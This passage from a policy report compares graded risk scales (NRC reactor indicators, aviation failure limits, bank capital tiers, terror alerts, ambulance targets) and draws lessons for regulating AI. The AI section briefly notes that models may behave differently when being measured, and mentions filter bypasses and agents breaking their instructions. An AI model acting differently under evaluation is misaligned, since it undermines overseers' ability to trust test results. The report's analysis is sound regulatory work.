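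Inspectors' findings get colours as well. Under the "significance determination process", an inspector first screens out findings that would not significantly increase risk and rates them green. NRC risk experts may then analyse the others, and the utility's staff can review the analysis. White means low to moderate significance, yellow substantial and red high. The designers wanted a colour to have the same meaning for safety whether it came from an indicator or an inspector, so that the two could be combined.

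Some of the most important qualities of a plant have no indicator, including human performance, how well the operator finds and fixes its own problems, and whether workers feel free to raise concerns. The designers expected trouble in these areas to show up eventually as poor results in one of the cornerstones.

### Where each colour begins

For some of the reactor safety indicators, mainly unplanned shutdowns and the availability of emergency equipment, the staff could tie the higher thresholds to core damage frequency, the estimated chance per year of an accident that badly damages the reactor's fuel. Analysts calculate this frequency with a probabilistic risk assessment, a model that traces the combinations of failures that could cause such an accident and gives each a probability. The 1999 design related the colours to core damage frequency as follows, with the values for unplanned shutdowns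 as an example.

| Colour | Meaning in the 1999 design | Added chance of core damage per year | Unplanned shutdowns per 7,000 hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| Green | Normal; the utility handles problems itself | Nominal | Up to 3 |
| White | Outside the normal range, but acceptable | Up to 1 in 100,000 | Over 3, up to 6 |
| Yellow | Acceptable, with a significantly smaller safety margin | Up to 1 in 10,000 | Over 6, up to 25 |
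| Red | Unacceptable; the plant should not normally run | Over 1 in 10,000 | Over 25 |

The staff based the boundary between green and white mostly on how plants normally performed. For each indicator with enough data, they took each plant's worst recorded value and set the boundary so that about 95 percent of plants fell on the green side. They preferred this to a formula based on the average and the spread, because a few very bad plants would have raised the average and loosened the threshold. They then checked the result against risk models and found that performance exactly at the boundary would raise a plant's yearly chance of core damage by less than 1 in 100,000.

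A white indicator therefore shows that a plant is unusual, not necessarily that it is dangerous. If the whole industry had been run badly, 95 percent of it would still have been green, and only the check against the risk models would have revealed the problem. The NRC's Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards, in a letter on the NRC website, advised that the thresholds for increased attention should be consistent with the definition of objectives. Being unusual is a reasonable criterion for looking more closely at a plant, but a poor reason to close it.

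The staff based the boundary between white and yellow on risk, though Travers concedes that no clear regulatory definition of unacceptable risk existed in numerical terms. They borrowed a guideline for utilities that want to change a plant's license terms. Under it, the NRC could accept a change that added between 1 in 1,000,000 and 1 in 100,000 to the yearly chance of core damage, with review and under certain conditions, but would not accept a larger increase. The staff reasoned that an uncorrected decline in performance amounts to a permanent change, and so should face the same limit. For the boundary between yellow and red, they simply multiplied that limit by ten.

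These figures relate to the safety goals the NRC adopted in a 1986 policy statement, under which a reactor accident should add no more than 0.1% to the risk of prompt death that an average person living near a plant already faces from other accidents. Nobody can observe that added risk directly, so the agency also uses a subsidiary goal, which an NRC policy paper gives as a core damage frequency of 1 in 10,000 per reactor-year. A red indicator therefore corresponds to an increase in core damage frequency as large as the whole subsidiary goal. In 1996 the advisory committee recommended making the core damage figure a fundamental goal, and NRC (1998) shows that the staff were still working through the consequences two years later.

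Core damage is an incomplete stand-in for harm to people. The Union of Concerned Scientists (2019) objects that plant risk assessments consider only damage to the reactor core, although the used fuel in a plant's storage pools is also a serious health hazard. Even a carefully derived threshold can't account for a danger that the underlying risk model omits.

### Counting scrams

A scram is a rapid shutdown of the reactor, triggered by the automatic protection system or by an operator. It does no harm in itself and usually means that the protection worked. But each scram requires the plant's other safety systems to work, so frequent scrams give them more chances to fail.

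The indicator measures unplanned scrams per 7,000 critical hours, which are hours when the reactor is sustaining a chain reaction. Seven thousand hours is about 80 percent of a year. A plant with four scrams in 8,000 critical hours scores 4 × 7,000 / 8,000 = 3.5 and is rated white. Using a rate prevents a plant from scoring well merely because it was idle for half the year.

The first threshold, three scrams a year, was easy to choose. The vast majority of plants had stayed below that for three years running, and the average in a separate study was 2.1. The utilities had assumed an average of 7.4 in their own risk studies, so a threshold of three raised no safety concern.

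To set the second threshold, the staff increased the frequency of ordinary scrams in computer models of individual plants until the yearly chance of core damage had risen by 1 in 100,000. They left rare and dangerous events, such as a break in a coolant pipe, at their usual frequency because such an event would bring inspectors to the plant anyway. Results from the models that the NRC and its contractors ran ranged from 5 to more than 10 scrams a year. NEI's results for another twelve plants ranged from 4.5 to 70. The staff chose 6, discounting the 4.5 because NEI had increased the frequency of the dangerous events as well as the ordinary ones.

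A threshold of six is cautious for most plants, but the same colour represents very different amounts of risk. Seven scrams would make any plant yellow. At the plant with the lowest result, they would add more than 1 in 100,000 to the risk, while the plant with the highest result would have to scram ten times as often to add that much. According to Travers, the staff had studied too few plants to decide whether different types should have separate thresholds, and they left the question for further work.

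The third threshold, where the red band begins, has little practical use, so regulators have to rely on the first two for this indicator. In the most sensitive model, it took nearly 30 scrams a year to raise the chance of core damage by 1 in 10,000, and in several others it took over 100. The staff set the threshold at 25, or one scram every twelve days of running, and described that level as "realistically unachievable".

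A related indicator had common thresholds that could understate the risk at an unusual plant. It counted more serious scrams, in which the plant also loses its normal way of removing heat, and turned white above four in three years and yellow above ten. The design of the Palo Verde plant rules out one of the backup cooling methods that other plants have, and the plant's model reached the yellow level of risk at 1.15 such scrams a year, or about 3.5 in three years. At that rate, the plant would still have been green under the common thresholds. The staff noticed this and said that such plants would need their own thresholds. By 2007, the reporting guideline described by NEI (2007) had replaced this indicator with "scrams with complications".

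For emergency diesel generators, the designers did adjust the threshold to the number a plant has. A plant with two generators is rated yellow when they are unavailable more than 5 percent of the time, and a plant with three or more when they are unavailable more than 10 percent of the time.

### Thresholds without a risk model

More than half of the proposed indicators had no usable connection to core damage, so NRC staff set their thresholds in other ways. For coolant system leaks, they used the limit in the plant's licence. The indicator turns white at half the permitted leak rate and yellow at the full rate. It has no red band because the licence already requires a plant over the limit to shut down within a short time. For security equipment, NRC staff and industry representatives used professional judgement. They agreed that barriers and alarms should be available 95 percent of the time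 and that the indicator should turn yellow below 85 percent.

The thresholds for emergency drills took more work, and they may be the closest precedent for AI. In a drill, the plant's staff must classify a simulated emergency, notify the authorities and recommend how to protect the public. The indicator is the share of these tasks they complete correctly and on time. There is no model for calculating how much a wrong notification adds to the chance of a death, so the regulator's staff went through old inspection reports. They counted 24 failures in roughly 680 opportunities in 1996 and 1997. The average success rate was 96 percent, both in those two years and in the two before, with a standard deviation of between 7 and 9 percentage points.

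A panel of NRC and industry experts set the two-year threshold for white at 90 percent, which is one standard deviation below the average, rounded up. It set the threshold for yellow at 70 percent by rounding down from about 73 percent, three standard deviations below the average, because a yellow rating has more serious consequences. It also set looser thresholds of 75 and 55 percent for the latest six months, to catch a sudden decline without punishing a plant for one bad drill.

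The utility grades its own drills, which is an obvious weakness. The rule therefore requires it to say in advance which drills will count, so that it can't leave out a drill that went badly. NRC inspectors also check whether the grading is accurate.

The staff tested the two-year threshold on past data and found that it would have flagged seven of 70 plants in 1996 and 1997. They also found that the measure had clearly failed at the Clinton plant, where the NRC identified many problems with emergency preparedness in 1998 even though drill results for the previous four years had looked outstanding. Travers reports this as a limitation of the thresholds and adds that a review of the plant's self-assessments would probably have found the problems. The staff planned to revisit the thresholds once they had more data. They set no red band for drills because no evidence could show that a particular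 score justified closing a plant.

### A plant gets worse

The response rule is called the action matrix. It has five columns, and a plant moves to the right as its colours get worse. In the 1999 version, a plant with everything green receives only the baseline inspections that every plant gets, and it fixes its own problems.

If a plant has four scrams in a year, one indicator turns white and the plant moves into the second column. The resident inspector and the inspector's superior meet with the utility, which has to correct the problem under NRC oversight, and inspectors follow up on the cause. If a diesel generator indicator also turns white, the plant stays in the second column because that indicator belongs to a different cornerstone.

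If a plant gets a second white in the same cornerstone, the NRC counts that cornerstone as degraded and moves the plant to the third column. A single yellow or any three whites would have the same effect. The utility must then assess itself under supervision, and more senior regional officials get involved. If the cornerstone stays degraded or a second one becomes degraded, the plant moves to the fourth column. A team of inspectors then examines the whole decline, the utility has to write an improvement plan, and the NRC can issue orders. A plant in the fifth column has unacceptable performance and is not normally allowed to run, and the NRC can suspend or revoke its licence.

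The staff had a quantitative reason to consider white indicators together, because several mild warnings can add more risk than one serious one. In the model of the Brunswick plant, setting all the indicators to the top of the green band raised the yearly chance of core damage by less than 1 in 1,000,000. Setting them all to the top of the white band raised it by between 14 and 21 in 1,000,000, which exceeds the limit of 10 in 1,000,000 that the designers had used for any single indicator.

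The matrix allows judgement only in the choice of response. Managers may respond more or less strongly than the column prescribes if they can justify it, but they may not change the colours to suit the response, so a lenient decision must be recorded as lenient. Without that rule, the easiest way to avoid an awkward order would be to reclassify the indicator as green.

The process also changed how the NRC uses fines. Under the old scheme, the NRC often issued them long after the violation, and the amounts were much smaller than the cost of repairs. It now generally reserves fines for violations such as deliberately misreporting required information or punishing workers who raise concerns.

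The wording of the colour definitions has become milder since 1999, at least for indicators. In the 1999 table, yellow meant a significant reduction in the safety margin and red meant unacceptable performance. On the NRC page as of August 2026, yellow means a minimal reduction and red a significant one. The change may only have made the wording consistent, since the 1999 action matrix already used the milder wording for a single yellow. Even so, anyone comparing a yellow from the design paper with a current one would need to check the definitions first.

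### How well the indicators warned

Before launch, the staff tested the indicators on past data from 33 reactors, including 14 from the watch list, to see whether the new colours would have picked out the plants that senior managers had worried about. As Travers acknowledges, this assumes that the managers had identified the right plants at the right time. The NRC was replacing their meetings partly because the managers' judgements were too subjective, so agreement with them is modest evidence, but the staff had no better standard to use.

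The indicators separated the best plants from the worst, but not average plants from declining ones. The most successful was a simple count of safety system failures, which turned white at some point between 1993 and 1997 for all 14 watch-list plants and for none of the superior ones. The scram indicator, which relied on risk modelling, identified five of the 14. The designers had given the failure count no yellow or red band because they couldn't connect it to core damage. A well-derived threshold doesn't necessarily predict best, and leaving out the cruder measure would have been a mistake.

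The indicators did less well as an early warning. The count of failures turned white for only six of the 14 plants in the year before they went on the watch list. Lowering the threshold from five failures to three would have flagged 12. The staff concluded that they would have to adjust the thresholds to match the managers' judgements better, but they kept the threshold at five in the proposal. Half of the watch-list plants had problems, such as design faults, that the staff didn't expect any indicator to detect.

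The harder test used eleven events between 1995 and 1997 that had come unusually close to core damage, meaning that the chance of damage, given what had already gone wrong, was above 1 in 100,000. An indicator at the plant had turned white in the previous year in only four cases, and in three of those the only white indicator was the count of sudden power changes. Two of the events involved emergency diesel generators that failed or were unavailable at plants where the generator indicator was well within the green range. The staff wrote that they expected a limited number of significant events to continue to occur with little or no sign of declining performance beforehand.

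Davis-Besse in Ohio was one of the plants in the test. The managers had considered it average, and every indicator for which the staff had data was green, but the staff had no data on its coolant leaks. Although the plant's indicators had been good, workers there discovered in 2002, two years after the new process began, that acid from leaking coolant had eaten a large cavity into the steel lid of the reactor vessel.

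That could happen because the leak indicator compares the rate of leakage with the licence limit, so a slow leak can stay green for years while it damages the metal around it. No indicator measured the condition of the lid. The designers left finding corrosion to inspectors and the plant's own maintenance programme, and for a long time neither found it. There was also no indicator for how well an operator finds and fixes its own problems, which was part of the trouble at this plant. The designers had assumed that such weaknesses would show up first in the cornerstone results, but this one did not. During the 1998 consultation, a member of the public had warned that reliability figures don't accurately reflect long-standing design problems. Corrosion is not a design problem, but the figures missed it for a similar reason, since equipment can go on working normally until it breaks.

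Green indicators are also of limited use because the method puts 95 percent of plants in the green band from the start. If the industry then improves and the thresholds don't change, nearly every indicator turns green. The industry had already improved so much by 1993 that the staff excluded older data, which would have dominated the results. When nearly every indicator is green, it may be because plants are safe or because the thresholds no longer separate the good plants from the rest, and readers can't tell which from the indicators alone.

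### What carries over to AI

The NRC's order of work carries over best to AI. A regulator could first divide a catastrophe into stages, as the NRC did, and then ask what it would need to know at each one. In an AI-assisted cyberattack, the stages might be that a model acquires the skill, its safeguards fail to stop an attacker from using it, the victim's defences fail, and nobody contains the damage. Tests exist for only some of these stages, but listing them all would at least show where a regulator has to send people instead of waiting for a test score. The rule that managers may change the response but not the colour rating would also work for AI unchanged, and would cost nothing to adopt.

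The NRC's method for setting its first threshold would only partly work for frontier AI. Using the normal range of 95 percent of plants makes sense for reactors, which are supposed to perform the same from year to year. A new frontier model is supposed to exceed the range of its predecessors, so almost every launch would cross a capability threshold set this way. But developers do want some quantities to stay stable, such as the share of attack requests that get past a filter, or how often per thousand hours an AI agent does something its instructions forbid. For these, a normal range could be a sensible trigger for a closer look, once several companies had counted them in the same way for a few years.

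The upper thresholds are harder to copy. The NRC had years of operating records, dozens of broadly similar plants and a type of risk model that both the industry and the regulator accepted, but its models' estimates of how many scrams would add the same amount of risk still differed by a factor of about fifteen. AI has no accepted model of this kind, and the number of attackers, which strongly affected the earlier invented derivation, has no counterpart in a scram count. For now, the drill thresholds are a more realistic precedent than the scram thresholds. A regulator following that precedent would collect the available data, have a mixed panel choose a number, publish how it was rounded and the known failures without presenting the number as a measure of risk, and review it after two years.

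Unlike most AI indicators, a scram is also unmistakable, fairly common and harmless in itself, so the NRC can learn from hundreds of them without anyone being hurt. A reactor doesn't behave differently because someone is counting its scrams, although a utility may be tempted to grade its own drills leniently. Testers can't assume that an AI model will behave the same way when it is being measured.

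The NRC can also back its colour ratings by ordering changes or closing a plant, and its resident inspectors are on site every day. AI companies have barely begun to let outside evaluators work inside them. Davis-Besse shows that even enforcement powers and resident inspectors aren't always enough. AI regulators who copied the indicators without the inspectors would be relying on measures that gave no warning in most of the eleven near misses.

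Reactors and models differ in what happens after a threshold is crossed. The action matrix can escalate slowly because the NRC can shut a reactor down in the fourth or fifth column, and the danger then falls sharply. A developer can withdraw a model that runs only on its own computers, but once it publishes the model's files or someone steals them, a regulator cannot recall every copy. For that kind of release, a regulator would have to start with the measures in the last columns of the matrix, before the files leave the developer's control.

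## The record of other graded scales: aviation, banking, terror alerts and ambulances

Reactor regulators have inspectors at every site and years of operating records to draw on, but most other regulators have had to set their scales with less. Aviation regulators derived a limit from an accident rate in three steps, and American banking law requires regulators to act when a bank falls into a lower tier. The US terror alert and England's ambulance target went wrong in different ways.

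### One in a billion

Koessler and colleagues cite an aviation limit under which a failure that would prevent a safe landing should have a probability of no more than one in a billion per flight hour. The US Federal Aviation Administration gives the history of that number in *System Design and Analysis* (2024), a circular that advises manufacturers on how to show that an aircraft's systems are safe enough.

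British regulators laid the basis for it when they certified Concorde. In the 1960s they put the rate of severe accidents at about one per million hours of flight, and roughly estimated that faults in aircraft systems caused a tenth of them. They reasoned that a new aircraft's systems should therefore cause a severe accident less than once in 10 million hours. Checking that all possible system failures together stayed below that figure proved onerous. So the regulators assumed that an aircraft had no more than 100 kinds of catastrophic system failure, and gave each an equal share:

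1/1,000,000 × 1/10 × 1/100 = 1/1,000,000,000

All three inputs are round numbers, and the last is an assumption made for convenience. But anyone can see how a different input would change the result. If an aircraft had 300 such failure conditions, each exactly at the limit, its systems would cause about three severe accidents in 10 million hours, three times the rate the regulators wanted.

The first input is also a modest objective. Regulators required that a new aircraft's systems do no worse than the existing accident rate, without asking how many deaths the public should accept. They could do this because decades of flying had produced a record of accidents. AI has no comparable record of catastrophes, so a regulator has no baseline rate to divide by 100.

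Less severe failures get looser limits, each a hundred times looser than the next.

| Class of failure | Typical effect | Highest allowed probability per flight hour |
|---|---|---|
| Minor | Slightly smaller safety margin, or some discomfort for passengers | About 1 in 1,000 |
| Major | Significantly smaller safety margin, possibly injuries | About 1 in 100,000 |
| Hazardous | Much smaller safety margin, or serious or fatal injuries to a few people | About 1 in 10 million |
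| Catastrophic | Two or more deaths, usually with the loss of the aircraft | About 1 in a billion |

Manufacturers can't verify the last row's rate of one failure in a billion hours through flight testing, because a fleet of 1,000 aircraft, each flying 3,000 hours a year, would need over 300 years to accumulate that many hours. Instead, they calculate the rate by multiplying the failure probabilities of individual parts. If a part fails once in 100,000 hours and its backup is unavailable one time in 10,000, both will be unavailable together about once in a billion hours.

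This works only if the failures are independent. A fire, or a mechanic who makes the same mistake on both parts, could make the true probability far higher than the calculated one. The FAA therefore also requires that no single failure cause a catastrophe, and it doesn't accept a low calculated probability as sufficient if experience indicates that the failure can occur. It also says the figures are not goals for the accident rate. The FAA has kept them since the 1970s because aircraft designed under the full set of rules, including those without numbers, have proved acceptably safe in service.

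The FAA exempts evacuation equipment from its probability calculations because too many factors affect an evacuation, and requires particular design features or reliability demonstrations instead. It also doesn't consider it feasible to quantify pilot errors. The worst misuses of AI would involve people who are trying to cause harm, and their behavior is surely harder to model than pilot error. An AI regulator could use the FAA's probability method for equipment, such as a monitoring system that sometimes goes down, but it would need a different method for attackers.

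### A bank with 2 percent left

American banking law has a much clearer objective than most safety regimes. Under *12 U.S.C. § 1831o*, regulators must resolve the problems of insured banks "at the least possible long-term loss to the Deposit Insurance Fund", which repays depositors when a bank fails. Anyone can add up the fund's losses afterwards.

The indicator is capital, roughly what would remain of a bank's assets if it paid all its debts. A bank with plenty of capital can absorb bad loans without costing depositors or the deposit insurance fund money. The law sorts banks into five tiers by their capital ratios: well capitalized, adequately capitalized, undercapitalized, significantly undercapitalized and critically undercapitalized. The regulator must get tougher with a bank as it moves down the tiers. An undercapitalized bank, for instance, must produce a plan to restore its capital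 and faces limits on its growth. The lowest tier starts when tangible equity falls to 2 percent of assets, according to American Banker's *GAO Becomes Bank Ally in Claiming Regulators Too Focused on Capital Levels*. The bank then has a short time to find a solution or be closed.

Congress had good reason to make these steps compulsory in 1991. The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, had reviewed how regulators used their discretion and found in *Bank Supervision* that they should have taken stronger measures in 37 of 72 cases. Regulators preferred to cooperate with bankers and often left problems unresolved, although banks typically improved when regulators took tough action. The review also warned that capital was typically a lagging indicator of trouble, but Congress still tied the new duties to capital.

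More than 300 insured institutions failed in the financial crisis that began in 2007, at an estimated cost to the fund of almost $60 billion, according to GAO's *Bank Regulation* (2011). Every failed bank that had gone through the tiered process, known as prompt corrective action, still caused a loss to the fund, and the losses were similar to those from failed banks that hadn't. Bad assets and poor management had shown up well before capital ratios fell below a threshold. GAO repeated its earlier criticism that the process depended too much on capital, as American Banker also reported.

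Reported capital lags behind a bank's real condition because losses on loans don't count until the bank writes the loans down. Suppose a bank has loans worth $100 million on paper and owes its depositors $92 million, so its capital is 8 percent. Property prices then fall, and the loans are really worth $90 million. The bank is now insolvent, but it still reports 8 percent until it writes the loans down. By the time it admits to enough losses to report 2 percent, it may have been insolvent for a year or more.

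The lowest threshold also leaves very little room for error, because it gives the fund a margin of only 2 percent, and a bank's books may be wrong by 10 percent. If a bank reports $100 million of assets against $98 million of debts, and the fund can sell those assets for only $90 million, the fund loses $8 million even if the regulator closes the bank on the day it crosses the threshold.

GAO's comparison covers only banks that failed, though, so it doesn't prove that the tiers were useless. It leaves out any bank that slipped into the undercapitalized tier, raised money under pressure from its regulator and survived, and one would expect compulsory early action to help such banks most. The comparison does show that compulsion couldn't make up for an indicator that changed late.

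### Five colours, and two of them never used

After the attacks of September 2001, the US government introduced a terror alert scale with five levels: green, blue, yellow, orange and red. Each colour had a name, from low to severe, and was supposed to prompt certain protective measures. According to Security Debrief, *Saturday Night Live* soon parodied the scale with levels running from off-white through cream, putty and bone to natural.

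The government used little of the scale. It never lowered the level to green or blue, so yellow became the default, according to FEDweek's *Federal Manager's Daily Report*. The Associated Press (2009) reported that the last change came in 2006, when officials discovered a plot to blow up airliners flying from Britain. They raised the level for aviation from yellow to red and then lowered it to orange. In November 2010 the Department of Homeland Security's *Homeland Security Advisory System* page still showed orange for airlines and yellow for everyone else. By then passengers had been on high alert for four years, so long that it was hard to distinguish from having no alert.

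A 17-member task force reviewed the colour-coded terror alert system in 2009. It found indifference at best and, at worst, a "disturbing lack of public confidence", as quoted in Truthdig's *Terror Alerts Stuck on Yellow*. Some members wanted to abolish the colours, but all agreed that the system needed reform if it was to continue, according to The Christian Science Monitor's *Panel to Homeland Security*. The task force recommended, among other changes, cutting the five levels to three.

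Seven years after the system's launch, the task force still thought the department needed to create criteria for deciding when to issue an alert, a protocol for applying them to new intelligence, and a staff to run the system in a crisis, according to the list quoted by Security Debrief. So nobody outside the department could check whether orange was the right colour on a given day. cubgovpubs' *Report Recommends Simpler Homeland Security Advisory System* (2009), a library's summary of the task force's report, notes complaints that the government had used the alert as a political tool. Without published criteria, such a complaint would have been difficult to refute even if it was false.

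The task force found that an alert system had "enduring merit", and it distinguished two audiences, institutions and the public. A police force can plan which buildings to guard at orange, but it's much less obvious what a family should do differently. In 2011 the department replaced the colours with alerts about particular threats, each with an expiry date, so when an alert expired somebody at least had to decide whether the threat was still there.

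### When the colours have numbers behind them

Giving each colour a measurable basis would have fixed part of the problem, but a scale with numbers on both axes can still mislead. Many organisations use a risk matrix, a table of probability against severity in which each cell has a colour. Cox (2008) analysed these tables mathematically in *What's Wrong with Risk Matrices?* and found that a typical matrix can correctly and unambiguously compare fewer than a tenth of randomly chosen pairs of risks. Where severe events are rare and mild ones common, the matrix can be "worse than useless", because it may rank risks less accurately than chance would.

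In an invented example adapted from Cox, an insurer sorts yearly risks into four cells by probability and loss. It counts a probability above 50 percent as high and a loss above $50 million as high. A cell is green if both are low, red if both are high, and yellow if only one is high.

| Risk | Probability | Loss | Colour | Expected loss per year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Warehouse fires | 35% | $40 million | Green | $14 million |
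| Dam failure | 5% | $70 million | Yellow | $3.5 million |

The insurer would attend to the dam first, although the fires cost four times as much on average. The same error can affect a whole class of risks. If the probability in percent and the loss in millions of dollars always add up to 75, so that worse events are always rarer, then every green risk has an expected loss of at least $12.5 million, and every yellow risk has a smaller one. Putting yellow risks ahead of green ones would then be wrong every time, so the insurer would do better by tossing a coin.

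The dam is arguably worse, because people object more to a single large disaster than to many small losses. HSE's separate limit for accidents that kill many people reflects such a view. That view is reasonable, but a matrix based on it should weight severity openly. This one doesn't, since it still rates the event yellow when the figures are swapped to give a 70 percent chance of losing only $5 million.

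It is less clear how often this happens in practice. Vatanpour, Hrudey and Dinu (2015), in *Can Public Health Risk Assessment Using Risk Matrices Be Misleading?*, applied a larger matrix to 12 infections that blood transfusions could transmit in Canada. The more severe infections were much rarer, as Cox's problem requires, but the matrix still put the real infections with higher risks in higher colours. The researchers found a reversal only after adding data points generated from a curve fitted to the real ones. Two generated points were yellow, with calculated risks of 0.21 and 0.5, while a real virus with a risk of at least 3 was green.

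A milder fault was visible without generated data. The green band contained risks from 0.003 to 3, a thousandfold range, so two infections with the same colour could deserve very different amounts of attention. Vatanpour and colleagues advise using a matrix to inform decisions but not to drive them. Matrices are also often coloured carelessly. Most of the oil-industry papers in a review published by SPE, a society of petroleum engineers, assigned colours inconsistently, so that some red cells stood for less risk than some yellow ones.

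AI risks fit the pattern that worried Cox, in which the more severe harms are less frequent. Chatbots give bad advice every day, but nobody has yet used one to start a pandemic. A regulator comparing such different risks would do better to record the estimated probability and harm of each, with their uncertainty, and assign a colour rating only when a response depends on it.

### Eight minutes

England's ambulance services had a simple target of reaching 75 percent of category A calls, those that might be immediately life-threatening, within eight minutes. The government said that meeting it could save up to 1,800 lives a year among people under 75 who had acute heart attacks.

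At first the eight-minute target had little effect. The services were supposed to meet it by March 2001, but in that year only three of 32 did, and the slowest reached 42 percent of its calls in time. From 2002 the government included the target in its "star ratings", which gave each health service organisation a public score from zero to three. Newspapers named organisations with no stars as failing, and their chief executives could lose their jobs. According to *Hitting and missing targets by ambulance services for emergency calls* (Bevan and Hamblin, 2009), 26 of 31 services reported meeting the target by 2004–05, and the slowest reported 68 percent. Response times hardly improved for less urgent calls, which had no eight-minute target in the ratings.

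Some of the recorded improvement was false. A health inspectorate, the Commission for Health Improvement, found that around a third of ambulance services had "corrected" their response times. *What's Measured Is What Matters* (Bevan and Hood, 2006) reproduces two of the patterns. In an accurate record, the number of calls falls unevenly as response times get longer, with no abrupt change at eight minutes. An altered record has a spike at eight minutes and a gap just after it, because nearly all the ambulances that arrived slightly late were recorded as arriving on time.

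To test whether a gap was more than chance, the inspectors fitted a trend to the calls answered between seven and eight minutes and used it to predict the number answered in the following minute. In most of the records where they judged the gap significant, the actual number fell outside the range that should contain it 95 percent of the time. They also had to rule out innocent causes. One service had a spike at every whole minute because its staff entered many of the times by hand and rounded them.

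Bevan and Hamblin report the inspectorate's estimate that corrections to response times improved a service's result by at most 6 percent, against gains of up to 20 percent since 1999. On those figures, most of the improvement was real, but the estimate covers only altered times. Each service also decided for itself which calls belonged in category A, and the share ranged from under 10 percent of emergency calls to over 50 percent. Staff at many services alleged that colleagues reclassified calls once they knew how long the ambulance had taken, although the inspectors found hard evidence of this only once. Services also started the clock at different moments. It's hard to say how much of the reported gains would remain if every service had counted the same calls in the same way.

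Other responses to the eight-minute target broke no rule. Some services allegedly moved ambulances from the countryside into towns, where a crew can reach more people in that time. Years later, according to Public Finance's *Flawed targets and the ambulance service*, dispatchers were sending several vehicles to the same call to make sure one arrived in time, and a quarter of all vehicles turned back before they got there.

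The target also set a sharp cutoff, although the medical benefit of arriving sooner increases gradually, with no jump at eight minutes. A Scottish study of cardiac arrests estimated that survival would rise from 6 percent to 8 percent if ambulances arrived within eight minutes, and to 10 percent if they arrived within five. Yet ambulance staff commonly felt that a crew who arrived after 8.01 minutes had failed, even if they saved the patient.

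### Rules for drawing a scale

Taken together, these records support some general rules for drawing a scale, though the evidence is much better for some than for others.

A scale should have exactly one tier for each distinct response. The terror alert had five levels, and its reviewers thought three would be enough. The FAA, by contrast, added a separate hazardous class to its regulation in 2024. Its 1982 guidance had three classes of failure, and the middle one covered both major and hazardous failures, whose limits differ by a factor of a hundred. A scale should also have a tier between "carry on" and "stop", so that a small change in the estimate can't switch the response from one to the other. eight2late's *Visualising content and context using issue maps* (2009) explains this requirement, which comes from Cox. OpenAI's High and Critical levels pass on this count, because each triggers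 a different duty. These points rest on logic and a little history, and they don't establish whether four tiers work better than three.

The boundary should come early enough to allow for both measurement error and the time it takes to respond. In an invented example, a model becomes dangerous when it can complete 28 steps of the 32-step simulated attack, tests may understate its ability by four steps, and new models gain three steps in the months it takes to build better safeguards. The response should then begin at 21 steps. The banking record strongly supports this principle, since GAO complained about late indicators before the law and again 20 years later, but it doesn't show how large the margin should be. The FAA advises building in extra caution when there is no good data for a new system, and relaxing it once experience in service justifies that. For AI, this would mean starting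 at 21 steps or lower, and requiring the developer to produce evidence before the boundary is raised to 24.

It also helps to track earlier warning signs, such as bad assets and poor management at the banks. But earlier signs are often vaguer. A bank could argue for months about whether its management is poor, but it can't easily argue about whether its capital is below 2 percent. A sensible compromise would let vague signs trigger an inspection and reserve compulsory orders for clear ones.

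Ambulance response times provide the best evidence that targets work better when missing them has consequences. Wales had the same eight-minute target as England from 1999 but did not tie it to star ratings, and has never met it. When its ambulance service fell short, the Welsh government lowered the target to 65 percent and then to 60, and the service missed those too. Scotland did similarly, reaching under 60 percent of calls in time. England differs from its neighbours in other ways, and some of its figures were doctored, but its lead over them is larger than the known doctoring could explain.

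Bevan and Hamblin describe a controlled experiment in Wisconsin, in which researchers publicised a report comparing the safety records of 24 hospitals. A second group of hospitals received reports privately, and a third group received none. The hospitals with public results made significantly greater efforts to improve than the other two groups. Patients didn't switch hospitals, but the managers of the poor performers acted because they feared for their reputations. An AI regulator without the power to stop a release could therefore still have some influence by publishing comparable results for every developer in a form that newspapers can print. It is unclear whether AI companies would care as much as the hospitals did, since a dangerous score may impress their customers.

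The evidence is most lopsided on protection against gaming. That people will game a threshold with serious consequences is about as well established as anything in this field, but how to stop them is not well established. Inspectors named the Wiltshire ambulance service among the worst offenders, yet an audit found that its control room staff were still altering times up to three years later, after at least two changes of leadership. They altered the times of nearly 600 category A calls. Exposure alone evidently wasn't enough to stop the gaming. Bevan and Hood point out that nobody audited the figures systematically, and suggest that a suspicious reader might think the government preferred not to look.

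It still seems worth fixing every definition in advance, including when the clock starts, and collecting a second measure from somebody who has no stake in the first. In 2004–05, English hospitals officially dealt with 96 percent of emergency patients within four hours, but only 77 percent of patients surveyed said they had been dealt with in that time. Patients may misremember, though probably not by that much. The statistical test for a spike would be of little use for comparing AI models, because it needs thousands of observations on either side of the threshold, and companies release only a few frontier models a year. A regulator would have to examine the raw logs of each evaluation or repeat the evaluation.

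An LSE summary of Bevan's research concludes that targets with sanctions can work where they measure something important that people can't easily manipulate, and may backfire where they are only proxies. It puts ambulance response times in the first group, which overrates them. Most AI indicators belong in the second. This is a reason to match the response to the quality of the indicator. A weak proxy can reasonably trigger more testing, as a nitrate result of 5 does, but an order to stop a release should rest on a measurement that the regulator has checked.

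## Surveys, laws and bills: who has defined unacceptable harm

Before a regulator can sensibly order a developer to stop a release, someone has to decide which harm the order should prevent and how much risk of it people will accept. Legislators in California and New York have begun to define the harm for AI, using figures of 50 casualties or a billion dollars of damage. Neither state sets a maximum probability for that harm, and experts only weakly support any particular way of choosing one.

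### What 166 experts agreed on

Schuett, Choi and colleagues (2025), in *Survey on thresholds for advanced AI systems*, asked experts how far they agreed with 98 statements about thresholds. They worked with the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), an intergovernmental body of mostly rich countries. Of the 379 people they invited, 166 took part in September and October 2024, and 116 finished the survey. A public consultation with open questions drew 45 participants in summer 2024.

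The survey grouped the statements under 13 questions, such as who should set thresholds, how many there should be and what a developer should do after exceeding one. Respondents rated the statements from −2 (strongly disagree) to 2 (strongly agree).

| Statement, shortened | Average answer |
|---|---|
| Outsiders should be able to verify thresholds | 1.56 |
| Conflicts of interest can influence how people set thresholds | 1.54 |
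| If a system exceeds a risk threshold, the company should examine it further before deployment | 1.49 |
| There should be a threshold above which risk is unacceptable | 1.25 |
| Thresholds should be numbers or ranges of numbers | 0.62 |
| A company may not deploy a system that exceeds a risk threshold | 0.00 |
| Governments alone should set thresholds | −0.42 |
| AI companies alone should set thresholds | −1.43 |

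The respondents were nearly as opposed to letting companies set thresholds now and governments take over later (−1.03), which is roughly what has happened so far. They preferred panels of governments, companies, academics, civil society and the people affected (1.08).

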